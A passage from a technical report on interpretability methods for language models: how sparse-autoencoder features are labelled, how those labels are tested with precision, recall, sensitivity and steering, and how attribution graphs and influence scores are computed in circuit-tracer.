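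A label may also have a score of up to 100 from OpenAI's prediction test, but many have none. Visitors can vote on labels, write their own, or generate new ones with a method and model they choose. The page shows which method and model produced each label, and often who requested it. A new label that a researcher generates for their own feature deserves some caution, because they could have generated several and reported the best.

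Feature labels have become cheap. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found the labels similar to human-written ones, though the open models did somewhat worse than the best closed ones.

The choice of examples affects the labels as much as it affects human readers. Bricken and colleagues had Claude write labels from examples across the whole range of activation. They tested each label on 60 new nine-token examples, half of them from across the range. OpenAI's test used a mixture of top examples and random texts. Bricken and colleagues point out that this mainly tests whether a label can separate strong activations from zero, because a sparse feature is inactive on most random text. A label can pass this test and still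 be wrong about all the intermediate activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise gives guidelines for labels that stay valid over a broader set of activating contexts.

Even a confident label can be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates in the most confident of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons.

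### Labels that also use the output

In May 2025, Neuronpedia began to give the labelling model more information. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* describes a version of OpenAI's method that adds the promoted words and a request to be concise. The labelling model sometimes failed to find a pattern and produced labels such as "unclear" and "seemingly random text and code snippets", which are more useful to a reader than a wrong label.

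The method that Lin introduced in June 2025, np_max-act-logits, changes the input more thoroughly. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, it is an attempt to reproduce the labelling that Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. It works as follows:

1. For each top activation, the software cuts out the 24 tokens around the peak.
2. It lists the token at each peak, and separately the token that comes right after it.
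3. It adds the ten words that the feature promotes most.
4. It asks a language model to find a pattern in this material. If the pattern is in the tokens that come next, the label takes the form "say X".
5. It asks for a short answer, with examples of padding to avoid, and tidies the result.

Lin made the change mainly because many features are about the next word rather than the current one. A method that shows only the activating tokens usually misses this. The table shows four Gemma-2-2B transcoder features as they appear on Neuronpedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both labels in each row, so the differences between them come from the method.

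| Feature (layer:number) | Older label | np_max-act-logits label | Top promoted words | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:5943 | "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code" | "cities" | Nairobi, London, Dublin | 3.179% |
| 20:14110 | "bracketed citation numbers within texts" | "say number 8" | Efq, RenderAtEndOf, itſelf | 4.610% |
| 21:11060 | two 1970s television shows and their bionic sound effects | "sounds" | sounds, sound | 4.794% |
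| 20:13710 | "phrases describing a physical reaction to horror" | "in" | Efq, uſed, raiſ | 0.730% |

For feature 21:5943, all ten promoted words on Neuronpedia are names of cities. Lin explains that the labelling model generated the label "cities" simply from these words. The label describes the feature's direct output well. The older label instead described the texts that activate the feature, as a mixture. The new label doesn't account for the political words and the code. It also doesn't make clear whether the feature fires on cities or predicts them, so a graph reader could easily assume the wrong one.

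Feature 20:14110 is the opposite case, because its promoted words have nothing to do with the number 8. The pattern is in the text, where every token that followed a peak was an 8. Lin gives the label as "say 8", while the page has "say number 8". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, had also missed the pattern with the older method and described citation numbers. The new label is an improvement, and it separates the feature from its neighbour 20:14009, which Neuronpedia labels "8" and whose older label says it fires on the digit itself.

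Still, the evidence only shows which texts the feature is active in, while the label "say 8" sounds like a claim about what the feature does. The feature might raise the probability of an 8 through the five layers after it, or it might be active in such places for another reason. Its direct effect doesn't settle this, since "8" isn't among the ten promoted words. To find out, someone would have to change the feature's value and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to write an 8.

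The "sounds" case is less clear evidence for the new method. The older label was 23 words about "The Six Million Dollar Man" and "The Bionic Woman", perhaps because the top passages included a text about them. But a user also ran the older method with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and got a label about sound and auditory experiences, so changing the labelling model was enough to remove most of the error.

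For feature 20:13710, the older labeling method identified the topic of the passages, and the newer one identified a single word. A reader needs both labels to guess that the feature responds to the "in" of phrases such as "recoiled in horror". The labels for feature 8:1979 differ in a similar way. The older one on Neuronpedia is "negative statements about gay people", and the newer one is "without". When labels disagree like this, a reader can only find out whether either is right by reading the passages.

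Using the promoted words to write a label makes the label better, but those words can then no longer be used to check it. Bricken and colleagues wrote their labels from activating texts alone. They then gave Claude each label and asked whether the feature would promote particular tokens. The feature promoted about half of them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. A reader can make the same comparison by eye on the density page, but the label on the "cities" page came from the promoted words, so their fit with it is not a test of the label.

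### Why the labels are so short

Language models tend to write full sentences, but Lin preferred labels like "story" to "tokens related to the word 'story'". Short labels are quicker to read and take up less screen space, which is scarce in an attribution graph. The new labels for layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders became the default text when a user hovers over a graph node. The design of the graph page thus influenced how much a label can express, and shortening a label first removes qualifications such as "only in citations".

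Lin concedes that the method may do worse on subtle patterns that span longer texts, since it aims for brevity and relies more on lists of tokens than on their full context, though Lin had not yet found an example. A 24-token window covers less than a fifth of a 128-token passage and less than a twentieth of a 512-token one, so it can omit context that a feature depends on. Suppose a feature fires on "is" only if the text asked about state capitals 40 tokens earlier. The labelling model would get the word "is" in a variety of surroundings, and might well label the feature "is".

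Neuronpedia later added a method for stronger labelling models, with the same window and the same ten promoted words but fewer instructions. One of its labels on Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* contains the labelling model's whole reasoning instead of an answer. The model had a list of ten peak tokens, only six of them distinct ("locked" appeared four times and "time" twice). It proposed several patterns, rejected one as too abstract, and broke off mid-sentence without an answer. If it had finished, the page would probably have shown a neat phrase of a few words, with no sign of how little evidence the model had.

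### Labels from natural language autoencoders

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe a way to label features without showing a language model any example texts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed by researchers working with Anthropic, is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns a vector of activations into an English description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. The verbalizer's input is normally a model's activation at one token of a conversation. Lin and Chanin instead gave it the vector of a single SAE feature and sometimes got a reasonable label, close to what the top passages suggested.

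A label produced this way doesn't depend on which passages are in the sample or how a prompt is worded, and it costs less than asking a leading commercial model. But Lin and Chanin call the work "super unscientific" and don't know why it sometimes succeeds. NLAs can also confabulate, producing fluent descriptions that are wrong.

They also tried three ways of using NLAs to score existing labels:

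- The first turns the label into a vector with the reconstructor and measures its cosine similarity to the feature's vector. The scores were almost always very bad. Lin and Chanin suspect that a feature's vector is too unlike the whole activations that the NLA normally handles.
- The second has the verbalizer describe the feature, then measures how similar in meaning the description and the label are. This worked "okay".
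- The third uses only the last paragraph of the description and worked slightly better. The NLAs on the site happen to write three paragraphs and to put the current token in the last, so the method may fail with other NLAs.

Only the first method compares the label with the feature itself, and it works poorly. The other two measure whether two automatic descriptions agree. A high score is some evidence for a label, since the verbalizer hasn't seen the passages the labelling model saw, but both descriptions can be wrong in the same way.

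## Testing a feature claim beyond its top examples

Before claiming that a feature represents Texas, a researcher has to test it on texts that aren't on its dashboard, compare it with a baseline and change its value while the model runs. Many convincing labels for neurons and features have failed such tests.

### Changing the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top examples for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, suggest a different interpretation in each of three datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events and began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket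 or briefcase.

To find out whether this neuron was unusual, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Of these sets, 25 held top examples for neurons, 33 held top examples for random directions in BERT's vector space, and 29 held randomly drawn sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets held top examples. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 82% of the random-direction sets, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

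The result for random directions is more worrying, because their top examples looked as coherent as those of neurons even though nobody trained these directions to represent anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's geometry. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so that topic differs between datasets. Annotators contributed too, since some saw patterns far more readily than others.

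Some directions kept their meaning. The researchers checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. In any single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs.

These figures don't apply directly to SAE features. Every sentence has some value along a BERT direction, so even a meaningless direction has ten top sentences, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text. Running an SAE feature on a second corpus of a different kind, and reading the top examples from each corpus separately, is still a sensible precaution.

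An easier check, for features with examples from the Pile, is to count how many of the dataset's smaller collections the top examples come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for each neuron's top examples and reports at least two collections for every set. If a feature's top 20 passages all look like court opinions, its label may describe court opinions rather than the feature.

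### Sensitivity to new texts

A dashboard can't show how often a feature misses its concept, because it lists only passages on which the feature fired. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* for an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they collected 15 activating snippets from two million tokens of text. Ten were top examples, and five came from a random draw that favoured stronger activations. Each snippet contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the traits the snippets had in common. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of these texts on which it fires.

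GPT-4.1-mini was not given a label when it wrote the new texts, so a low score points to a fault in the feature, not in its label. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general. Testing a label requires writing the new texts from it, and a low score could then reflect a fault in either the label or the feature.

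The researchers sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 passed their filters. Of these, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Most of these 1,347 were sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, 23 (1.7%) on a fifth or fewer, and 8 (0.6%) on none. Three of those eight may have failed because of the test itself, since their new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature. Texts with little before the target word failed more often, and about 30% of all the new texts had five or fewer tokens before it.

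Poor imitations don't explain most of the failures. Human annotators took 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature and compared each with that feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were new. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of texts that had activated the feature. They rated only one failed text "unrelated".

The true share of insensitive features may be higher, because the filters removed many features that were likely to be insensitive. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens. They also left out features that often stopped firing when their own examples were cut to snippets, as 79% of the features they evaluated in SAEs of this size did. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on a longer context.

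Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one does. For example, a "math" feature may not fire on algebra if the SAE also has an "algebra" feature. The Arabic feature that missed the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fired, may be a similar case.

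Ten texts per feature are enough to estimate averages over thousands of features, but not to support a claim about one feature. A feature that fires on 80% of the texts that fit the claim has about an 11% chance of firing on all ten, and one that fires on only 20% has the same chance of firing on none.

### Precision and recall

The opposite error is a feature that fires on texts its label doesn't fit. To measure both errors together, Jing Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as a prediction of when a neuron fires. Let $L$ be the set of test texts that fit the label and $A$ the set on which the neuron is active. Then

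$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision in this sense is sensitivity, and recall is what this report has called specificity. Researchers who treat the feature as a detector of the concept use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, so anyone reporting these figures should write out the fractions.

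Checking that a label fits a feature's top examples estimates only the label's recall, and only for the strongest activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, because every picture that activates the neuron shows a pet and an animal. Their precision differs, at 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", because only three of the six animals are pets. But precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", which also scores 1 even though it misses the cat.

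Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures that researchers use to score labels. They made correct labels too narrow in one test and too broad in another, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including F1 and the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual activity. But correlation failed when the test set consisted of top examples and random texts, which is how OpenAI scored its neuron labels.

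Huang and colleagues found that labels with high scores can still be inaccurate. They tested the labels of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, all of which OpenAI's method had scored at 0.8 or more. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the text fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

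Each label had received its high score in a test on only ten texts, five top examples and five random ones. Suppose that a label is "2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". The test exposes the error only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. Among these 300 neurons, OpenAI's score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1).

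Label evaluation has since become broader. *FADE* (2025) scores a label on four measures, because relying on one often gives an incomplete or misleading picture. Three of them concern what activates the feature: whether texts written from the label activate it, whether texts that fit the label activate it, and whether the texts that activate it fit the label. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), FADE has a language model rate how well each text matches the label as 0, 1 or 2, then discards every text rated 1. This avoids disputes over borderline texts, but a label's errors are often in those texts, so the number discarded is worth reporting.

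### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a feature is labeled "Texas" and its top 20 passages are all about Texas. A researcher then tests it on 100,000 new passages, 250 of which are about Texas, and it fires in 400 of the 100,000.

| Activation | Passages where the feature fires | Passages about Texas among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above half of the maximum | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Between a tenth and half | 110 | 66 | 60% |
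| Below a tenth | 250 | 46 | 18% |
| All | 400 | 150 | 37.5% |

The feature fires on 250 passages, 150 of which are about Texas, so precision is 150/250 = 0.60. There are 400 passages about Texas in total, so recall is 150/400 = 0.375, and F1 is 0.46. The top 20 passages did not show this because they all came from the first row.

A broader label isn't necessarily better. Suppose "southern US states" also fits all 20 top passages, and fits 1,000 passages in the whole sample, including 300 of the 400 where the feature fires. Recall doubles to 0.75, but precision halves to 0.30 and F1 falls to 0.43.

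The researcher could also count the feature as active only above half its maximum activation. Precision is then 38/40 = 0.95, but recall drops to 38/250 = 0.15. The data therefore support a narrower claim, that strong activation is a reliable sign that a passage is about Texas, although most passages about Texas don't produce it.

Researchers can estimate precision, the share of activations that are about Texas, from a random sample of the 400 activations instead of reading all 100,000 passages. A sample of 50 would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If they instead read the same number from each row, as many dashboards encourage, they have to weight each row's share by the number of activations in that row. A simple average of the three shares would be 58%, far above the true 37.5%. Recall, the share of Texas passages that activate the feature, is harder to estimate because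 only one random passage in 400 is about Texas. Researchers have to get Texas passages in a way that doesn't depend on the feature, such as searching for keywords or having a language model write them.

### Comparing with an untrained model

An accurate label can describe something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open research models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. As a control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the activations carried no consistent information about the words.

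Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which highlighted tokens in a set of passages were real activations. The researchers scored its answers with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was larger in the smallest model.

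This is probably because a random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find features for single words. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "papers" in passages about sandpaper, proofreading and vehicle licences. Its label described papers as written documents used in writing, research and education, and on a dashboard it would look like a feature about documents.

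Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only trained models had features that fired on many different words and still had accurate labels.

Other results limit the conclusion. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, which fits the larger gap in small models. An earlier study of chess-playing models also found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is different because its useful concepts need not be rare in the way that words are. One could also object that the labels for random models are often correct, since the "papers"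 feature does fire on "papers". Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be accurately describing the simple computation a random network performs. They claim only that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found something the model learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

To test a claim that a single feature represents Texas the place, a researcher can compare the feature's label with a simpler baseline, such as the rule "fires on the word Texas". If the rule predicts the feature's activity as well as the label does, the evidence supports a feature for the word rather than the place. It is easy to write texts that distinguish the two, using phrases such as "the Lone Star State", which refers to the place without the word, and "Texas hold 'em", which contains the word but refers to poker.

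### Testing the effect on the output

The tests so far don't show whether the model uses the feature. In their second experiment, Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values between prompts. For instance, GPT-2 XL might process "The year after 2023 is" with a neuron set to the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001.

The researchers used tasks that depended on numbers, verbs, times or places, and changed the neurons whose labels best matched the concept. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, this worked about as well as changing randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the concept worked far better, so the model had relevant neurons that the labels failed to identify. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

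These were neurons with labels from 2023, and SAE features might be expected to do better. The newer evidence is mixed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, summarise earlier work in which features that respond clearly to a concept in the input seldom have a clear effect on the output. In their own experiments they steer a feature by adding its direction to the residual stream:

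$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,\hat w_f$$

Here $\hat w_f$ is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $c$ sets the steering strength. One feature of Qwen3-1.7B had top examples in which an AI disclaims being human, so strengthening it should produce more disclaimers. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer, but none did at $c = +1000$. At $c = +500$, about a third of the typical length of $h$, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B made the model speak as "we", in fluent text. A researcher who tries only one strength can miss such changes.

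Features that cleanly change a text's style when steered may not be common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen searched 50 Qwen features, following a plan set in advance, and found no other clean change of style, because steering strong enough to change the style had already damaged the text. Standard checks for repetition and length missed this damage even when the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Anyone who steers a feature should therefore read the output as well as score it.

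Steering also needs a baseline, because any large change to the activations will change the output. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, 7 of 72 texts filled up with placeholder words. Random directions that disturbed the activations equally did this in 6 of 2,400 texts. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of SAE features in multiple-choice questions, uses a stricter baseline of random features that are active on the same question. The effect grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases for the selected features and 46.6% for the random ones. The first figure alone might have looked like modest support for the selected features.

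An intervention can even produce the predicted result through a part of the model that normally plays no role. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens when researchers swap values along one direction $v$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the values along $v$ on prompts A and B, the swap changes the activations on prompt B to

$$h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

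Suppose $v$ is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second is dormant: it can change the answer but has the same value on both prompts, so the model doesn't use it to tell them apart. The first part makes $p_A - p_B$ large, and the swap adds that difference along the dormant part too. The answer then changes as predicted, even though neither part plays the role the researcher would attribute to $v$. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in the neuron activations inside MLP layers, and argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

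Researchers can test a single feature without forcing it to values it never takes by switching it off in texts where it is naturally active. For example, they could switch off the "say number 8" feature from the previous section just before an 8 in ordinary text, then compare how much the probability of "8" falls with how much it falls when they switch off other features that are active at the same positions.

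The result also holds only for the use tested. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) distinguishes between reading a feature to monitor whether a concept is present and writing to it to change the output. It reports five cases where a feature decisively passed the test for one use and scored exactly zero on the test for the other. It advises repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, because the new version of a feature may behave differently.

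### Order and cost

It makes sense to start with the tests that take little effort and are likely to change the label, since tests of the old label have to be redone when it changes. The amounts below are rough guides for a claim about one feature.

| Order | Test | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read examples from the whole activation range | 50 to 100 passages, mixed with some where the feature is inactive | About an hour of reading |
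| 2 | Try new texts written from the label | At least 20 that fit and 20 near misses | One or two language-model queries and Neuronpedia's test field |
| 3 | Compare with a single-word rule | Texts that separate the word from the concept | A few more minutes |
| 4 | Change the dataset | A few million tokens from a different source | Some programming and a graphics processor |
| 5 | Switch off or steer the feature | Several strengths, and other active features for comparison | Hundreds or thousands of model runs |
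| 6 | Compare with an untrained model | New SAEs for a randomised copy of the model | Training on about 100 million tokens for each SAE |

The last test is worth the effort only for claims about a whole SAE or a labelling method. Steering takes less computing power than it might seem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen worked on a laptop, and limited one eight-billion-parameter model to 2,000 texts to keep the run under ten hours.

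If the first test leads to a new label, the passages that suggested it can't also confirm it, so the final figures should come from new texts. Barez and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for success before starting and reporting every result, including the failures. They concede that a full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies. The fifth test is essential for a claim that the feature is a step in a circuit, but a researcher who claims only that it responds to Texas can leave that test out.

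## Generating an attribution graph and reading its scores

A claim about a circuit depends on how its features affect one another, even if each feature has passed its own tests. An attribution graph shows these effects for a single prompt. The software calculates them in a simplified copy of the model that gives identical results on that prompt, because in the original model the effects of separate features don't add up to their joint effect.

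### Choosing a prompt and transcoders

A graph explains the prediction at the last position of the prompt, so the prompt has to stop just before the word of interest. The prompt's wording can also affect how well the model performs. To study addition, Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" in front of "36+59=" because their 18-layer test model did much better with it. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the text "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", and the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 44%. This probability is worth checking first, since a graph can't explain an answer that the model doesn't give.

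The user also needs transcoders for all the model's MLP layers. For Gemma-2-2B, circuit-tracer offers per-layer transcoders (PLTs) from Gemma Scope and two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), one with 426,000 features and one with 2.5 million. The choice changes the graph. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. One PLT path included a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the model takes.

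### Freezing attention and normalisation

The software first runs the original model on the prompt and records what happens at every layer and position. The transcoders' encoders turn the recorded MLP inputs into feature activations. In the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained, on the order of a hundred out of millions of features are active at each position.

The software then fixes two parts of the model at their recorded values. One is the attention pattern, the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from each earlier one. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that an attention head at position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's output is

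$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j$$

where the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. The weights normally depend on the text in a complicated way. Once they are constants, the output is just a weighted sum of the vectors $h_j$.

The other part is normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its size before attention and MLP layers use it. A fixed divisor makes the effects exact, as a small example shows. Suppose two features write to the residual stream in perpendicular directions, with strengths 3 and 4, and normalisation divides by the vector's length, 5. A later feature that adds the two parts receives 3/5 + 4/5 = 1.4.

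If someone switches off the weaker feature, the length drops to 4 and the later feature receives 4/4 = 1, a fall of 0.4. Switching off the stronger one instead leaves 3/3 = 1, also a fall of 0.4. The two falls add up to 0.8, although the features together supplied 1.4. If the divisor stays at 5, the falls are 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4.

When attention patterns and normalisation are frozen and transcoders replace the MLPs, the only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's activation function. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show how the model computed them.

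### Adding error nodes

Transcoders don't reproduce the MLP outputs perfectly. For every layer and position, the software subtracts the transcoder's reconstruction from the recorded MLP output and adds the difference back as a constant. Each difference becomes an error node. The Dallas prompt fills 11 positions, including the marker at the start of the text, and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so the prompt's full graph can have up to 286 error nodes.

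Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model. On this one prompt, all its activations and logits are identical to the original's.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a path back beyond them. In an extreme case from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input. They think the CLT did poorly because the text was too unlike its usual input. The problem also occurs with less unusual prompts. In their joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that error nodes are in many cases "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits.

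### Calculating the edges

Besides error nodes, the graph contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. For an edge from a feature $s$ to a node $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight, which is how much the target's input rises per unit of the source's activation. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and its virtual weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.4, the edge is 2. A negative edge means the source suppresses the target.

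The virtual weight depends on what the source writes, what the target reads and what lies between them:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction in which the source writes to the output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target's encoder reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ accounts for every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, because those have their own edges. A PLT feature writes to one layer, so it has one term in the sum, while a CLT feature has one for each layer it writes to before the target.

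A feature's input before its activation function is the sum of its incoming edges plus constant bias terms. Suppose the "Texas" feature receives 2 from the "Dallas" feature, 1.5 from a feature for American cities, −0.5 from a feature for other countries and 0.4 from error nodes. Its input is then 3.4, plus any bias.

Two edges with the same weight can differ in importance. An edge of 2 is more than half of this feature's input, but it would be minor for a feature whose incoming edges add up to 50. Raw weights are therefore comparable only between edges that lead to the same node.

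Researchers usually measure a feature's effect by switching it off and rerunning the model, which takes one run per feature. With the frozen model, the software can instead start from a target and calculate how sensitive that target is to a change at every earlier point. This takes one backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. Multiplying the sensitivities by what each source writes gives all the target's incoming edges at once. A graph with 1,000 active features and ten candidate tokens takes 1,010 backward passes.

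Long prompts take a lot of computation because the number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the number of possible edges grows with its square. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. To save time, they sometimes start at the output and calculate incoming edges only for the nodes that seem to matter most so far.

### Default settings

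By default, circuit-tracer traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking as many as it needs to reach 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. For the Dallas prompt that Hanna and colleagues used, the five most likely tokens were "Austin" (44.1%), "not" (7.7%), "the" (5.3%), "Texas" (4.1%) and "Fort" (3.6%), which add up to 64.8%. The next five can add at most 18 percentage points, for a total of 82.8%, so the graph includes all ten. If the model had given "Austin" 96%, the graph would have only one output node.

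A graph's summary scores weight each output token by its probability. In this example, "Austin" gets about half to two thirds of the weight and words such as "not" and "the" get the rest, so the scores only partly reflect "Austin". Users who run the library themselves can choose other targets, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Texas", which better suits a claim about why the model named the city and not the state.

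The documentation for version 0.5.0 of the library by Hanna and colleagues gives these defaults for its command-line tool:

| Setting | Default | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 10 | The most tokens to trace back from |
| Output probability | 0.95 | The share of probability at which the tool stops adding tokens |
| Feature nodes | 7,500 | The most features the tool includes |
| Batch size | 256 | How many backward passes run together (speed and memory only) |
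| Node threshold | 0.8 | How much influence the nodes keep after pruning |
| Edge threshold | 0.98 | How much influence the edges keep after pruning |

These values can vary between versions and examples. The sample code in the circuit-tracer paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95, so a graph made from that code would have fewer edges. The 7,500-feature limit matters mainly for long prompts, since a prompt with a hundred active features per position would reach it after 75 tokens.

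### Influence

The nodes that matter most for an answer may have no direct edge to it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate each node's influence, which counts all the paths from that node to the output. They start by converting the edges into shares. Each node's incoming edges become positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\hat A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The influences of all nodes on one another form the matrix

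$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

where $\hat A$ covers paths of one step, $\hat A^2$ paths of two steps, and so on. The sum is finite because no path in the graph returns to its starting point.

A toy graph with one prompt token, two features and one output token shows how this works. Each row of the table lists where a node gets its input.

| Node | From F2 | From F1 | From the token | From error nodes |
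|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| F2 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| F1 | – | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |

F2's only path to the output is its direct edge of strength 0.6, so its influence is 0.6. F1 has a direct edge of strength 0.2 and a path through F2 of strength 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so its influence is 0.5. F1 is almost as influential as F2, although its direct edge is a third as strong.

Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it measures how much passes through a node, regardless of whether the node makes the answer more or less likely. Suppose a logit receives +3 from a feature, −3 from an error node and +1 from a token. The feature and the error node cancel, leaving a net input of 1, but each gets a share of 3/7. A reader has to look at the signs of the original edges to tell a supporting feature from a suppressing one.

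Influence predicts what happens when researchers change the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted the change in the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of switching off the earlier one was 0.72. That is high enough to decide which features to examine first, but a correlation over many pairs doesn't confirm any particular edge.

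### Replacement score and completeness score

Both scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the definitions for a graph with one output token $o$:

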